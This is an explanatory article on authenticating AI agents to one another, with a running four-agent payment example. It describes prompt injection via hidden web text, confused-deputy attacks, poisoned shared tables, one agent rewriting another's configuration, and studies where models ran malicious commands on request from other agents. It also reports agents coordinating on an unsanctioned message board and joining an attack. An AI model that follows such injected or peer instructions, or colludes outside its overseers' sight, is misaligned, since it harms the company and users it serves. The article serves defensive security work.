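# Mutual authentication between AI agents and sub-agents as a way to contain a compromised agent

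## Agents, sub-agents and three kinds of compromise

In mutual authentication, two parties each prove their identity to the other before they work together. Programs on company networks have long done this, and engineers now apply it to AI systems in which one agent hands parts of a job to others. These systems read web pages, emails and documents that strangers wrote, and some of their agents hold keys to bank accounts or production databases. An attacker who takes over one agent may be able to reach the rest through the channels the agents use to cooperate.

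### How agents divide work

An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and acts through tools until a task is done. The model only produces text. Ordinary code reads that text, carries out the action it specifies (a search, a database query, a payment) and puts the result into the model's next input. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft of recommended practices by engineers from AWS, OpenAI, Okta and other firms, describes this loop. It treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software that needs a name and credentials just as a server does, and notes that a tool may itself be another agent. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has since adopted the draft.

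A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts or calls to do part of its task. The agent that divides the task and assigns the parts is the orchestrator. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent breaks a research question into pieces and starts three to five sub-agents in parallel. It gives each one an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. The sub-agents search separately and return condensed findings, which the lead agent compiles into an answer. When the instructions were too short, one sub-agent strayed into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. With the models of mid-2025, the multi-agent system still beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test, though such systems used about fifteen times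 as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as a chat.

Sub-agents need not run in separate places. Schifter (2026), in *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, describes an assistant at the cloud data company Eon whose orchestrator routes questions to specialists. About twenty of them run in one service, where handing over a task is an ordinary function call. Three had to run separately. One held production credentials that the orchestrator should not have, another had to follow a different release schedule, and the third represented agents that customers might plug in, whose source code Eon would never see. Identity becomes a practical problem once sub-agents run separately, because it is much harder to be sure who sent a network request than who called a function inside the same program.

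Eon connected the three through A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol that Google published in April 2025 and that the Linux Foundation now oversees. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces it to four objects. An agent card is a file that lists an agent's abilities, address and authentication method. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as working or completed. Messages carry text and data between agents, and an artifact is what the task produced. The caller cannot see the other agent's model, memory or tools. A2A also has no standard field for the identity of the person who asked the original question, so Schifter's team had to put it in a field meant for something else.

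### The running example

Suppose a company uses four agents to deal with its suppliers. The Planner is the orchestrator, which takes requests from staff and assigns work to the other three. The Reader reads web pages, the Mailer sends email from the company's address, and the Payer pays invoices. When someone in accounts asks for the month's bills to be paid, the Planner sends the Reader to the suppliers' websites for invoices and payment details. The Reader returns a summary, and the Planner then instructs the Payer to pay and the Mailer to notify the suppliers.

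Each agent runs as a separate program on its own machine, and any of the four can open a network connection to any other. Only the Payer has the credential for the company's bank account. The Reader can only fetch pages and report on them. Judged by its permissions alone, it is the least dangerous of the four, but it is also the one that works entirely on text written by outsiders.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

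Proof of identity relies on key pairs. A key pair is two mathematically related numbers, a private key that its owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature for a message, a short string that is valid only for that message. Anyone with the public key can check that the matching private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the message since. Forging a signature without the private key is computationally infeasible.

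To test who is at the other end of a connection, the Planner sends a random number it has never used before, and the other party signs it. A valid signature shows that this party has the private key now and is not replaying an old signature, but it does not show that the key belongs to the Reader.

A certificate fills that gap. It is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name, usually with an expiry date, and the service that signs it is the issuer. The Planner then needs to know only the issuer's public key in advance to check the certificate of any agent it meets. This makes the whole scheme depend on the issuer, because whoever controls it can produce a valid certificate in the Payer's name.

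Agents also use tokens, which are strings they get from an issuer and attach to their requests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists signed tokens and certificates as the ordinary ways to give an agent a verifiable identity. A signed token contains the agent's identifier, the issuer's name and an expiry time, and the receiver checks the issuer's signature.

Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it, as with a cinema ticket. Jones and Hardt (2012) define it this way in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the standard for using bearer tokens on the web. API keys, the long secret strings that many online services give their customers, are also bearer credentials. Kasselman and colleagues advise against using them for agents because they typically last a long time, are hard to replace and do not convey an identity. Still, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*,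 report that 45.6% of organizations run their agents on shared API keys, and that only 21.9% treat an agent as having its own identity.

A bound token works only together with a private key held by its rightful owner. One way to build it is DPoP, which Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify as follows:

1. When the agent asks for a token, it signs a small proof with its private key, and the issuer ties the new token to the matching public key.
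2. With every later request, the agent signs a fresh proof. This covers the web address and type of the request, the time, a unique identifier and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the token.
3. The receiving server checks the signature, and checks that the key behind it is the one to which the issuer tied the token.

Someone who copies the token from a log file therefore has a string that no properly configured server will accept.

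### Authentication and authorization

Everything so far concerns authentication, which establishes who a party is. Authorization determines whether an identified party may do a particular thing. The web's error codes distinguish the two, but their names are confusing. Under Jones and Hardt's standard, a server answers an expired or malformed token with code 401, "Unauthorized", although it was the proof of identity that failed. It answers a valid token that does not cover the requested action with code 403, "Forbidden".

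In the example, the Reader might connect to the Payer, present a valid certificate and request a payment of 5,000 euros. Authentication succeeds because the certificate and key really are the Reader's. Authorization should fail because the company never allowed the Reader to order payments. If the Payer's programmers implemented only the authentication check, the Payer will send the money.

The same distinction applies to agent cards. An agent's operator can sign its card, but Ghumare points out that a valid signature proves only that nobody has altered the card. Whether to send work to the organization behind the key is a separate decision. Otsuka and colleagues make the distinction more sharply for workload identity, the verifiable name given to a running piece of software, which they write "authenticates the container and not the content". The check establishes which program is communicating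 but does not guarantee what that program will do next.

### Lateral movement and containment

Attackers usually get in through a weak system and then work their way towards a valuable one. MITRE, whose catalogue of attack techniques is a standard reference for defenders, defines lateral movement as the techniques adversaries use to enter and control further systems on a network. They may install remote-access tools or log in with legitimate credentials, which can be harder to notice. Among agents, lateral movement is an attacker's progress from the first compromised agent to others. Because agents act on the text they receive, an attacker may be able to do this without running any code on the second machine, which is rare on conventional networks.

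Containment means keeping the attacker's reach small, where reach is the set of agents or actions the attacker can affect from one compromised agent. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, stress that the impact depends on the authority an attacker can reach through those agents as well as on their number. Ten more compromised Readers would matter less than one compromised Payer. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) warns that a compromised coordinator may pass malicious authority to many agents below it. Losing the Planner is therefore worse than losing the Reader, which has no agents under it in the example.

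### What the attacker holds

The term "compromised agent" covers situations that differ a great deal in what the attacker has. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed design for identity between organizations, lists prompt injection, stolen certificates and compromised agents as separate threats. Applying this separation to the Reader gives three cases.

Suppose a supplier's web page contains text, hidden from human visitors, that tells any AI reading it to report new bank details for that supplier. This is prompt injection, and if the Reader's model follows the instruction, the attacker has a **hijacked model**. They can steer the model's output, and so what the Reader reports to the Planner and which tools it calls. They have no copy of the Reader's key and cannot log in anywhere, and their control is unreliable because the model may ignore the text. But the code around the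 model is intact, and it keeps opening connections and signing messages in the Reader's name.

Whether a compromise stays within this case depends on whether the developer lets the model access the agent's credentials. Kasselman and colleagues require that the model have no such access, so that injected text cannot make it disclose them. A developer who pastes an API key into the model's instructions, or gives the model a tool that can open the file containing the key, removes that protection. A hijacked model can then disclose the key in a single message, which turns this case into the next one.

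With a **stolen credential**, the attacker has a copy of the Reader's key or token and uses it from elsewhere. The copy may come from a log file or a crash report, both of which Kasselman and colleagues name as places where tokens leak. The attacker no longer has to manipulate a model. They write their own requests, and every server that accepts the credential treats those requests as the Reader's. A bearer token works immediately and until it expires or the issuer withdraws it; the lifetime in Jones and Hardt's sample response is 3,600 seconds. But a bound token is useless unless the attacker has also copied the private key. The real Reader keeps working and may show no sign of trouble.

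The most complete of the three is the **captured host**, where the attacker controls the process or machine running the Reader, perhaps through a flaw in the software that displays web pages. They can rewrite what the model reads, replace its answers, and take any secret in memory or on disk. Some machines keep private keys in a chip that signs on request and never releases the key. The attacker then can't copy the key, but can still use it while they control the host. Fett and colleagues discuss the equivalent for an application in a web browser, where malicious code inside the application can have the key sign anything. They see "most likely no feasible defense" at that level beyond keeping such code out. The code can even sign proofs dated in the future and send them away for later use, unless the server requires each proof to contain a value the attacker could not have predicted.

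An agent may also be malicious from the day it joins, as a customer's plug-in at Eon could be. Its owner then has everything that a captured host would give. An attacker may also take over the issuer or another shared component, which Yang and colleagues class separately from control of a member agent.

Suppose the Reader is compromised in one of these three ways. Each of the four agents has its own key pair and a certificate from the same issuer, and no two agents exchange messages until each has proved its identity to the other. The attacker wants the company's money, and only the Payer can transfer it. Does mutual authentication between the agents protect the Payer?

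## How a compromise spreads when agents do not check who is speaking

Without authentication, each of the four agents accepts any connection and acts on any request in the right format. An attacker who has compromised the Reader can then try to reach the company's money by sending the Payer a message that claims to come from the Planner, tampering with memory or files that several agents use, taking a credential that several agents share, or changing another agent's configuration. An identity check stops the forged message but not the configuration change. Its effect on shared memory and shared credentials depends on how the company has set them up.

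### A message that claims to come from the Planner

The Payer takes its orders from the Planner. In a simple design, an order is structured text with a sender, an amount and an account number. An attacker who has captured the Reader's host opens a connection to the Payer, writes "Planner" in the sender field and orders a transfer. The Payer cannot tell this from a real order, because whoever writes the message also fills in the sender. The attacker could also skip the Reader and send the order from any other machine that can reach the Payer over the network.

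An attacker who has hijacked only the Reader's model is limited to what the Reader's code allows. If the code gives the model a tool for messaging other agents, the injected text can make the model write to the Payer in the Planner's name. If the code only lets the Reader return a report to the Planner, the attacker cannot contact the Payer.

An identity check stops the forgery if the Payer's code uses the result, because the Reader's key cannot produce a signature that matches the Planner's certificate. If the code verifies the connection and logs the caller's name, but then passes the message to a model that relies on the name "Planner" in the text, the forged order may still go through.

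Some attacks work without impersonation. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a third-party search agent that asks every other agent on the system to unlock the front door. The smart-lock agent responds by calling its unlock tool, which the search agent has no permission to use. Security researchers call the lock agent a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The attack also works when the search agent is not malicious but retrieves content that contains the instruction. Authentication would correctly identify the search agent as the sender, but the door would still open unless a rule barred search agents from unlocking doors.

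The attacker can also use the hijacked Reader to lie to the Planner. The Reader reports new bank details for a supplier, the Planner copies them into its order, and the Payer receives a genuine payment order from the Planner. Every sender in this chain is who it claims to be, but the Payer cannot tell that the account number came from a stranger's web page. Yang and colleagues warn that a series of valid exchanges can become unsafe when a summary or hand-over drops the origin of the information. Schneider (2026), in *AI agents as attack pivots*, calls the result "agent-mediated lateral movement". The attacker moves between systems using the agent's own permissions, without stealing a credential or opening a new network path.

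If the Planner looks outside the company for help, it can be deceived before anyone sends it a message. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) studies this risk in A2A's agent cards. The orchestrator's model reads the free text in a card when it chooses an agent, so anyone who registers a domain can publish a card that exaggerates an agent's abilities or contains instructions to the model. Signing the card, which the protocol leaves optional, does not prevent this. Another model can screen cards for such text, but how well this works depends heavily on the model. On real cards with inserted attacks, the best model caught 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. On a set of invented cards, nine models caught between 25.8% and 92.3%.

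### Shared memory and files

Agents that work together often keep a common store of notes, past results or documents. Suppose a company has a table of suppliers and their bank details. The Reader updates it when a supplier's website changes, and the Payer looks up the account number there before it pays. An attacker who steers the Reader's output can put a false account number in the table, which the Payer then uses for its next payment to that supplier. The Reader never contacts the Payer, and the false number stays in the table even after the company finds the injected web page and restarts the Reader. Yang and colleagues separate this route from messaging because stored information can carry an attacker's influence into later work, long after the original exchange has ended.

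Authentication helps here if the database accepts changes only from agents that prove who they are, and records which agent wrote each row. An outsider then cannot write to the table, and the Payer's code can refuse bank details that only the Reader has vouched for. But the company gave the Reader the job of updating the table, so a poisoned row that the Reader wrote is properly authenticated, and the record of its author does not show whether the account number is right.

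An incident in February 2026 shows how shared storage can connect programs that never exchange messages. Cline, an AI coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort public problem reports from its users. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that text in a report's title could make this agent run a command and tamper with a cache, a store of temporary files, that the project's release process also used. The release process held the token for publishing new versions. Eight days after Khan's disclosure, someone used a stolen publishing token to release a version of Cline that installed an unauthorized package on users' computers. According to Schneider, the public advisory confirms the theft of the token and the unauthorized release but does not establish that the attacker followed Khan's route, although Schneider thinks this very likely. On that route, the sorting agent had no publishing token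 and never connected to the release process, so there was no interaction between the two in which to check identity.

Agents can also find such channels without an outside attacker. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the AI evaluator METR reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them went on to join an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

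### One credential for several agents

The quickest way to give four agents the access they need is to create one powerful token and let the Planner pass it to the others. The Reader then holds a token that the bank's server accepts, so an attacker who copies it from the Reader's log can call the bank directly without going through the Payer. If the Reader's code attaches the token to every request and lets the model choose the address, a hijacked model might also call the bank without seeing the token.

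Authentication cannot tell apart agents that share an identity. All four agents would present the same token, so the bank's server could not distinguish the Reader from the Payer. The company's logs would record every action under the same name. If the company discovered the theft, it would have to withdraw the token from all four agents.

An attacker cannot use this route if each agent has its own credential and the bank accepts only the Payer's. Mutual authentication requires separate identities, so a company that introduces it has to give each agent its own credential, at least for connections between agents. It could still leave an old shared key in place for the bank or the database. Otsuka and colleagues found that shared API keys are common, so in many organizations an attacker who compromises one agent would already have a key that other agents use.

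### Another agent's configuration

An agent's behavior depends on files it loads at startup. These files contain its standing instructions and list the tools it may connect to and, in many products, the commands it may run without asking a person. Anyone who can write to them can change the agent's behavior without sending it a message.

In September 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger showed how a compromise can spread between two coding assistants that developers often use on the same project. In Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, a prompt injection hijacks GitHub Copilot, which then adds a malicious entry to Claude Code's configuration. The next time the developer starts Claude Code, it loads the entry and runs the attacker's code. Claude Code can then alter Copilot's files. Vendors had already responded to Rehberger's earlier work by restricting agents from changing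 their own settings. As Willison (2025) pointed out, running several agents side by side gets around this restriction, because one agent can change another's settings. Rehberger reported the case to Microsoft, which did not consider it severe enough for an immediate fix.

In the running example, the attacker could do the same if the company kept all four agents' settings in one folder that each of them could write to. The Reader would add a line to the Payer's instructions, and the Payer would obey it after its next restart. The Payer would still have its own key and a valid certificate, so it would pass any identity check by another agent. The attacker might also change which certificate issuer the Payer trusts, so that the Payer would accept certificates the attacker had made. File permissions prevent this. Rehberger recommends making each agent's configuration inaccessible to the others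 and asking the user before an agent writes to such files.

### Whether models refuse requests from other agents

A developer might hope that the receiving model would refuse a harmful request whoever sent it. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested this on 18 models available in July 2025, among them GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In every test the researchers tried to make an agent install malicious software on the machine where it ran. They varied how the instruction reached it:

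- In direct injection, they put the instruction into the agent's prompt. Seventeen of the 18 models (94.4%) carried it out.
- In poisoned retrieval, they hid it in a document that the agent consulted while answering an innocent user's question. Fifteen models (83.3%) carried it out.
- In the peer request, an agent with no access to a command line read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent that had such access. All 18 models carried it out.

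Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models resisted at least one of the other attacks but executed the command when another agent sent it. The percentages are shares of models, and the researchers classed a model as vulnerable if even one of up to 18 attempts succeeded (six wordings, each run up to three times). A score of 100% therefore does not mean that every request worked, although the most effective wording did have a success rate of 100% for peer requests, compared with 77.8% for poisoned retrieval.

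Other works quote different figures for the same study. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives 41.2% for direct injection, 52.9% for poisoned retrieval and 82.4% for peer requests. These match 7, 9 and 14 out of 17, so they probably come from an earlier version of the study that tested 17 models. Peer requests had the highest rate in both sets of figures.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply laxer standards to other agents than to people, but either of two differences between their tests could account for some of the compliance. The receiving agent's whole job was to execute what the calling agent sent it, and the command arrived without the pressuring language that surrounded it in the other tests. The cause matters less to the company than the outcome, because real sub-agents also exist to carry out what an orchestrator sends them.

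Whether the attack succeeded depended on the receiving agent's tools. When the researchers gave three of the models a tool that could only test a network connection, the peer request failed on all three. Each model picked out the network address and ignored the rest of the command. With a tool that had more options, including one that could start other programs, the attack succeeded on all three again.

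These results are for mid-2025 models and are hard to compare directly with tests from 2026. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) attacked a system of six agents. The success rate was 31% for injection from one agent to another and 28% for attacks that turned the compromise of one agent into a failure of the whole system. The category that included manipulated tool outputs had a higher rate, 43%, so messages between agents were not the weakest point in this system. These rates appear to be per attempt, whereas Lupinacci and colleagues counted models that failed at least once.

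*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an orchestrator grants power to a sub-agent because of the name it displays, using newer models including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3. Each of the 1,890 tasks had one orchestrator and four sub-agents, one of which had a harmful or careless goal. In some tasks the researchers changed a sub-agent's label, such as its supposed model family, but not the model behind it. When they swapped the family labels, orchestrators obtained the risky sub-agent's response nearly three times as often.

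When another sub-agent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases on average. With the same supporting software, the rate was 48.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 100% for Kimi-K2.6. Such contradictions were uncommon, and the risky sub-agent remained in control after a contradiction in 760 of the 27,826 valid runs. But even when the orchestrator had to consult all four sub-agents, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks and decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

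Authenticated labels would stop an attacker from swapping names, but they would not help when the sub-agent with the harmful goal displays its true name. Mao and colleagues tried three defenses, and hiding the identity labels from the orchestrator worked most consistently. That suggests keeping the verified name in the code that decides permissions and out of the text the model reads.

### How many systems check

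OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, counts insecure communication between agents among the ten main risks of AI agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe it as spoofed messages that misdirect whole clusters of agents, and list the abuse of identities and privileges and poisoned memory as separate risks. Their announcement gives a named case for six of the ten risks, but not for insecure communication. The public evidence for this risk consists mostly of experiments and measurements of how few systems have a check in place.

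Many developers build agents with ready-made frameworks, so the frameworks' default behavior matters. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined three popular frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to tools. They considered four threats. Injected text may lead an agent to misuse authority it legitimately holds. A thief may replay a stolen token from elsewhere. Injected text may also lead an agent to acquire permissions beyond its task. An attacker may compromise a sub-agent that has more authority than its task needs. In the table, "open" means that the default settings do not prevent the threat.

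| System | How the researchers examined it | Misused authority | Stolen token | Extra permissions | Compromised sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | Ran it | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| CrewAI 1.15.13 | Read the code | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | Read the code | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| MCP authorization rules, July 2026 | Read the specification | Open | Partly closed | Open | Open |

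MCP gets a partial mark for stolen tokens because it requires each token to specify the server it is for, so a token stolen from one server does not work at another.

Dantuluri and Sundi also derived eight requirements for a well-governed system. Every grant of authority should trace back to a person and should only narrow as it passes between agents. Tokens should work only for their rightful holder and expire soon. The system should replace keys automatically, make revocation take effect promptly and keep an audit record that nobody can alter unnoticed. Code outside the model should decide what an agent may do. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen meet none of the eight by default. The MCP rules meet the requirement for short token lifetimes and partly meet five others, but they do not require authority to narrow between agents or an audit record.

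Only the LangGraph rating comes from a test on a running system. The researchers replaced the model with a script to test whether anything outside the model would block a forbidden tool call, and nothing did. A separate comparison of standards in the same paper scores MCP differently on key replacement, revocation and the audit record. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this problem, and they propose their own authorization broker. However, they cite an independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic that also found no check on individual tool calls in LangGraph and two other toolkits. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system, so developers who want one have to add it.

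Field measurements exist mainly for MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. If a remote server requires no credentials, any program that can reach it over the network can use its tools. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices, sent each the protocol's opening message, and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. A manual check of 100 of these found one false match.

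Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without any authentication. Another 2,312 (29.00%) used a fixed token or API key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, the framework behind the bearer tokens described earlier. The share without authentication somewhat overstates the immediate danger, because most of the open servers that the researchers sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. However, one was a company's customer database, intended for internal use, where anyone who connected could query over 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers reported the flaw, and it now has an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

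Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that did use OAuth in depth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. The most common kind, found in 96.6% of the servers, involved dynamic client registration, which lets a new program register itself with a server automatically. Many of the flaws could lead to leaked data or a stolen account.

The 119 are a small and unrepresentative part of the 2,428. The researchers kept only the 1,118 servers that advertised automatic registration, then removed duplicates and servers they could not test. The untestable servers included 316 behind strict company access controls, which may well be better protected. All 119 had flaws, but we can infer little about the whole population from this, except that using OAuth does not guarantee using it correctly. The flaws exist partly because the rules are new. The first version of MCP, in November 2024, did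 not require remote servers to authenticate anyone. OAuth became the required framework in March 2025, and the protocol's maintainers revised the rules again in June and November of that year.

A later survey, *Exposed by Design* (2026), found that 380 of the 414 servers it tested (91.8%) lacked OAuth. That figure includes servers with fixed tokens, so the comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, although the two samples differ. Many of the fixed tokens were predictable or even empty, so they offered less protection than their number suggests. Across a wider group of 640 servers, the survey counted 687 tools that could run operating-system commands and required no credential, so an attacker who finds such a server does not need to compromise an agent first.

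There is much less to count for direct connections between agents. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 published A2A agent cards. A2A makes authentication optional for the agents these cards describe. Most agents that hand work to one another probably do so inside company networks, as the four in the running example do. An outside scan cannot detect whether those agents check who is calling.

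## How two agents prove their identities to each other

Two programs usually prove their identities when they open a network connection, before either gives the other any work. The standard method is TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that protects nearly all web traffic. When someone visits a website, normally only the website proves its identity through TLS, and the visitor logs in afterwards with a password. In mutual TLS, both sides present a certificate and a signature. The Internet Engineering Task Force published the current version, TLS 1.3, in 2018 and reissued it in July 2026 as *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*.

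### The TLS 1.3 handshake

Suppose the Planner connects to the Payer to order a payment. The next section explains how each agent gets its private key and certificate.

The Planner picks a secret random number x and sends the Payer gˣ, where g is a fixed public number, along with 32 random bytes and a list of the cryptographic methods it supports. The Payer picks its own secret y and replies with gʸ and another 32 random bytes. Each agent raises the value it received to the power of its own secret, which gives both of them gˣʸ. Someone recording the traffic sees gˣ and gʸ but can't feasibly compute gˣʸ from them. The two agents derive encryption keys from this shared number and encrypt everything that follows.

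Because the Planner and the Payer discard x and y after the exchange, an attacker who steals the Payer's private key next month still cannot read traffic recorded today. But the Planner cannot tell from the exchange who sent gʸ. An attacker on the network could run one exchange with the Planner and another with the Payer, and read everything they send each other.

The Payer therefore sends its certificate next. The Planner checks the issuer's signature, the expiry date and the name. A programmer can easily forget to check the name, which is dangerous here because all four agents have certificates from the same issuer. A captured Reader that managed to answer in the Payer's place would present a valid certificate, made out to the Reader. If the Planner checks only that the certificate is valid, it will send the payment order to the attacker. The rules for the name check are still unsettled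 for workloads. At an IETF meeting in July 2026, the group drafting them was discussing whether workload certificates should contain an internet domain name.

Certificates are public, so anyone can present a copy of the Payer's. To prove that it has the matching private key, the Payer signs a hash of the transcript, which is every handshake message so far, including both random values, gˣ, gʸ, the list of methods and the certificate. An old signature fails because the Planner sends a new random value in each handshake. An attacker who runs separate exchanges with the Planner and the Payer fails because the two would have seen different values for gˣ and gʸ. The signature also lets the Planner detect an attacker who deletes the strong methods from its list to force the use of a weak one.

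The Payer then sends a final check called Finished, a code computed over the transcript with a key derived from gˣʸ. It proves that the party who signed also knows the shared number. If the protocol had neither Finished nor encrypted certificates, a captured Reader on the path between the two could replace the Planner's certificate and signature with its own. The Reader would not learn the encryption keys, but the Payer would believe that everything the Planner sent came from the Reader. After such a swap, the Planner's and Payer's transcripts contain different certificates, so with Finished the codes do not match and the Payer closes the connection.

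In ordinary TLS, the client now sends its Finished message and the handshake ends. In mutual TLS, the Payer has also asked for a certificate, so before its Finished message the Planner sends its certificate and a signature over the handshake transcript so far. The Payer checks both in the same way and can then attribute every message on this connection to the Planner.

The company has to configure the Payer to require a certificate from the client. The standard lets a server accept a client that sends no certificate as anonymous, and the server does not confirm that it accepted a certificate. The Planner therefore could not tell a misconfigured Payer from a correctly configured one.

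### Lowe's attack on the Needham-Schroeder protocol

It may seem excessive to sign the whole transcript when a fresh random number already proves that the other side has its key. A much shorter protocol shows what can go wrong. Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published it in 1978, and it relies on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with an agent's public key but only the matching private key can decrypt it. Leaving out the messages that fetch the public keys, a conversation between the Planner and the Reader takes three steps:

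1. The Planner sends the Reader a random number N₁ and its own name, encrypted for the Reader.
2. The Reader sends back N₁ with a random number of its own, N₂, encrypted for the Planner.
3. The Planner sends back N₂, encrypted for the Reader.

Only the Reader could have read N₁ and only the Planner could have read N₂, so each seems to have proved its identity. However, the protocol has a flaw that a formal analysis Needham co-wrote in 1989 did not uncover. Gavin Lowe found it in 1995, seventeen years after the protocol was published.

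The attack needs a dishonest participant with a legitimate key of its own, such as a captured Reader. The Planner also has to start a conversation with that participant, as an orchestrator does all day. The attacker then runs two conversations at once:

1. The Planner sends the Reader N₁ and the name "Planner", encrypted for the Reader.
2. The Reader decrypts this, encrypts it again for the Payer, and sends it on.
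3. The Payer, taking this for a message from the Planner, replies with N₁ and its own number N₂, encrypted for the Planner.
4. The Reader cannot read the reply, so it forwards it to the Planner unchanged.
5. The Planner finds the N₁ it was expecting, decrypts N₂, and returns it encrypted for the Reader.
6. The Reader now knows N₂ and sends it to the Payer, encrypted for the Payer.

The Payer has completed the protocol and concludes that it is talking to the Planner. If the agents use the two secret numbers to authenticate later messages, the Reader can order a payment in the Planner's name. Lowe's example was a bank that accepts a forged transfer order. The attacker never needed the Planner's private key, because the Planner followed the protocol and decrypted the one number the attacker could not read.

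Lowe's fix adds one field, the responder's name, to the second message, so the Payer's reply contains N₁, N₂ and "Payer". The Reader cannot remove the name because it cannot decrypt the reply. The Planner, which expected an answer from the Reader, sees the wrong name and stops before it reveals N₂.

This restores a property Lowe called agreement. If the Payer finishes believing it has talked to the Planner, the Planner must also believe it was talking to the Payer. In the original protocol, the Planner thought its partner was the Reader.

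In TLS 1.3, the signatures provide agreement. Suppose the Planner connects to the captured Reader, and the Reader tries to use the Planner's signature to log in to the Payer as the Planner. The signature covers a transcript that contains the Reader's certificate, and the Payer accepts only a signature over a transcript that contains its own certificate. If the Reader instead relays all messages between the Planner and the Payer unchanged, the Planner receives the Payer's certificate where it expected the Reader's, and the name check fails.

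Earlier versions of TLS did not always provide agreement. In 2014, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues showed that a malicious server could impersonate one of its clients to another server, even when the client authenticated with a certificate, by exploiting how TLS 1.2 resumed and renegotiated connections. Cas Cremers and colleagues used an automated proof tool to find a similar flaw in a draft of TLS 1.3, in time for the designers to remove it. These flaws are a good reason for a company to use an existing implementation of TLS rather than design its own exchange for its agents.

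### What a stolen key should not allow

An attacker with a copy of the Reader's private key and certificate can pose as the Reader to any other agent. No authentication protocol can prevent this, because the key is the only thing that distinguishes the Reader from anyone else. If the protocol is poorly chosen, the attacker can also pose as the Planner or the Payer to the Reader, which cryptographers call key-compromise impersonation.

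Stealing one agent's secret can let the thief impersonate other agents to that agent. If the Planner and the Reader prove their identities with a shared password, anyone who copies it from the Reader can pose as either one. Public keys do not automatically solve the problem. Suppose the Reader has a permanent secret exponent r, the Planner has p, and they recognize each other by their ability to compute gʳᵖ. A thief who has r can compute that number from the Planner's public value gᵖ, then call the Reader and pass the check as the Planner. The thief can impersonate any other agent to the Reader in the same way if that agent's public value is known.

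In TLS 1.3 with certificates, the Planner proves its identity to the Reader with a signature that only the Planner's private key can produce. The Reader checks the signature with the Planner's public key, so stealing the Reader's private key does not help an attacker forge it. TLS 1.3 can also use a secret shared in advance instead of certificates, and an attacker who steals that secret can pose as either party.

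This protection matters most when the thief does not control the Reader's host and the real Reader is still working. The Reader will still refuse tasks from a false Planner and will not send it reports. An attacker who has captured the Reader's host gains little from impersonating other agents to the Reader, because they can directly change what it accepts.

### Proxies and proof in each message

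TLS authenticates the two ends of a connection, but in many company networks the Planner and the Payer are not on the same connection. Kasselman and colleagues list proxies, load balancers, gateways and protocol translators as intermediaries that end one TLS connection and start another. The Planner then proves its identity to the proxy, and the Payer sees the proxy's certificate instead of the Planner's. The proxy can add a line to the request naming the caller, but the Payer has to trust the proxy to name the caller correctly. An attacker who captures the proxy can impersonate any agent behind it, and one who can reach the Payer without going through the proxy can forge the line.

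Alternatively, the Planner can sign each message, so that the proof passes through the proxy with the request. An IETF working group called WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is writing standards for this. Its draft *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026) defines an identity certificate for connections and an identity token for messages. The token contains the agent's name, its public key and the issuer's signature. Anyone can copy the token, so the sender must also prove that it has the matching private key.

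Campbell and Schwenkschuster (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Proof Token*, describe the simpler way to provide that evidence. It resembles DPoP, the method for bound tokens described earlier. The Planner makes a second, short-lived token for the request and signs it with its private key. Four fields do most of the work:

- `aud`, the audience, normally contains the web address to which the Planner is sending the request.
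- `exp` is the time at which the proof expires, usually seconds or minutes away.
- `jti` is an identifier that the sender never uses twice, for example 128 random bits.
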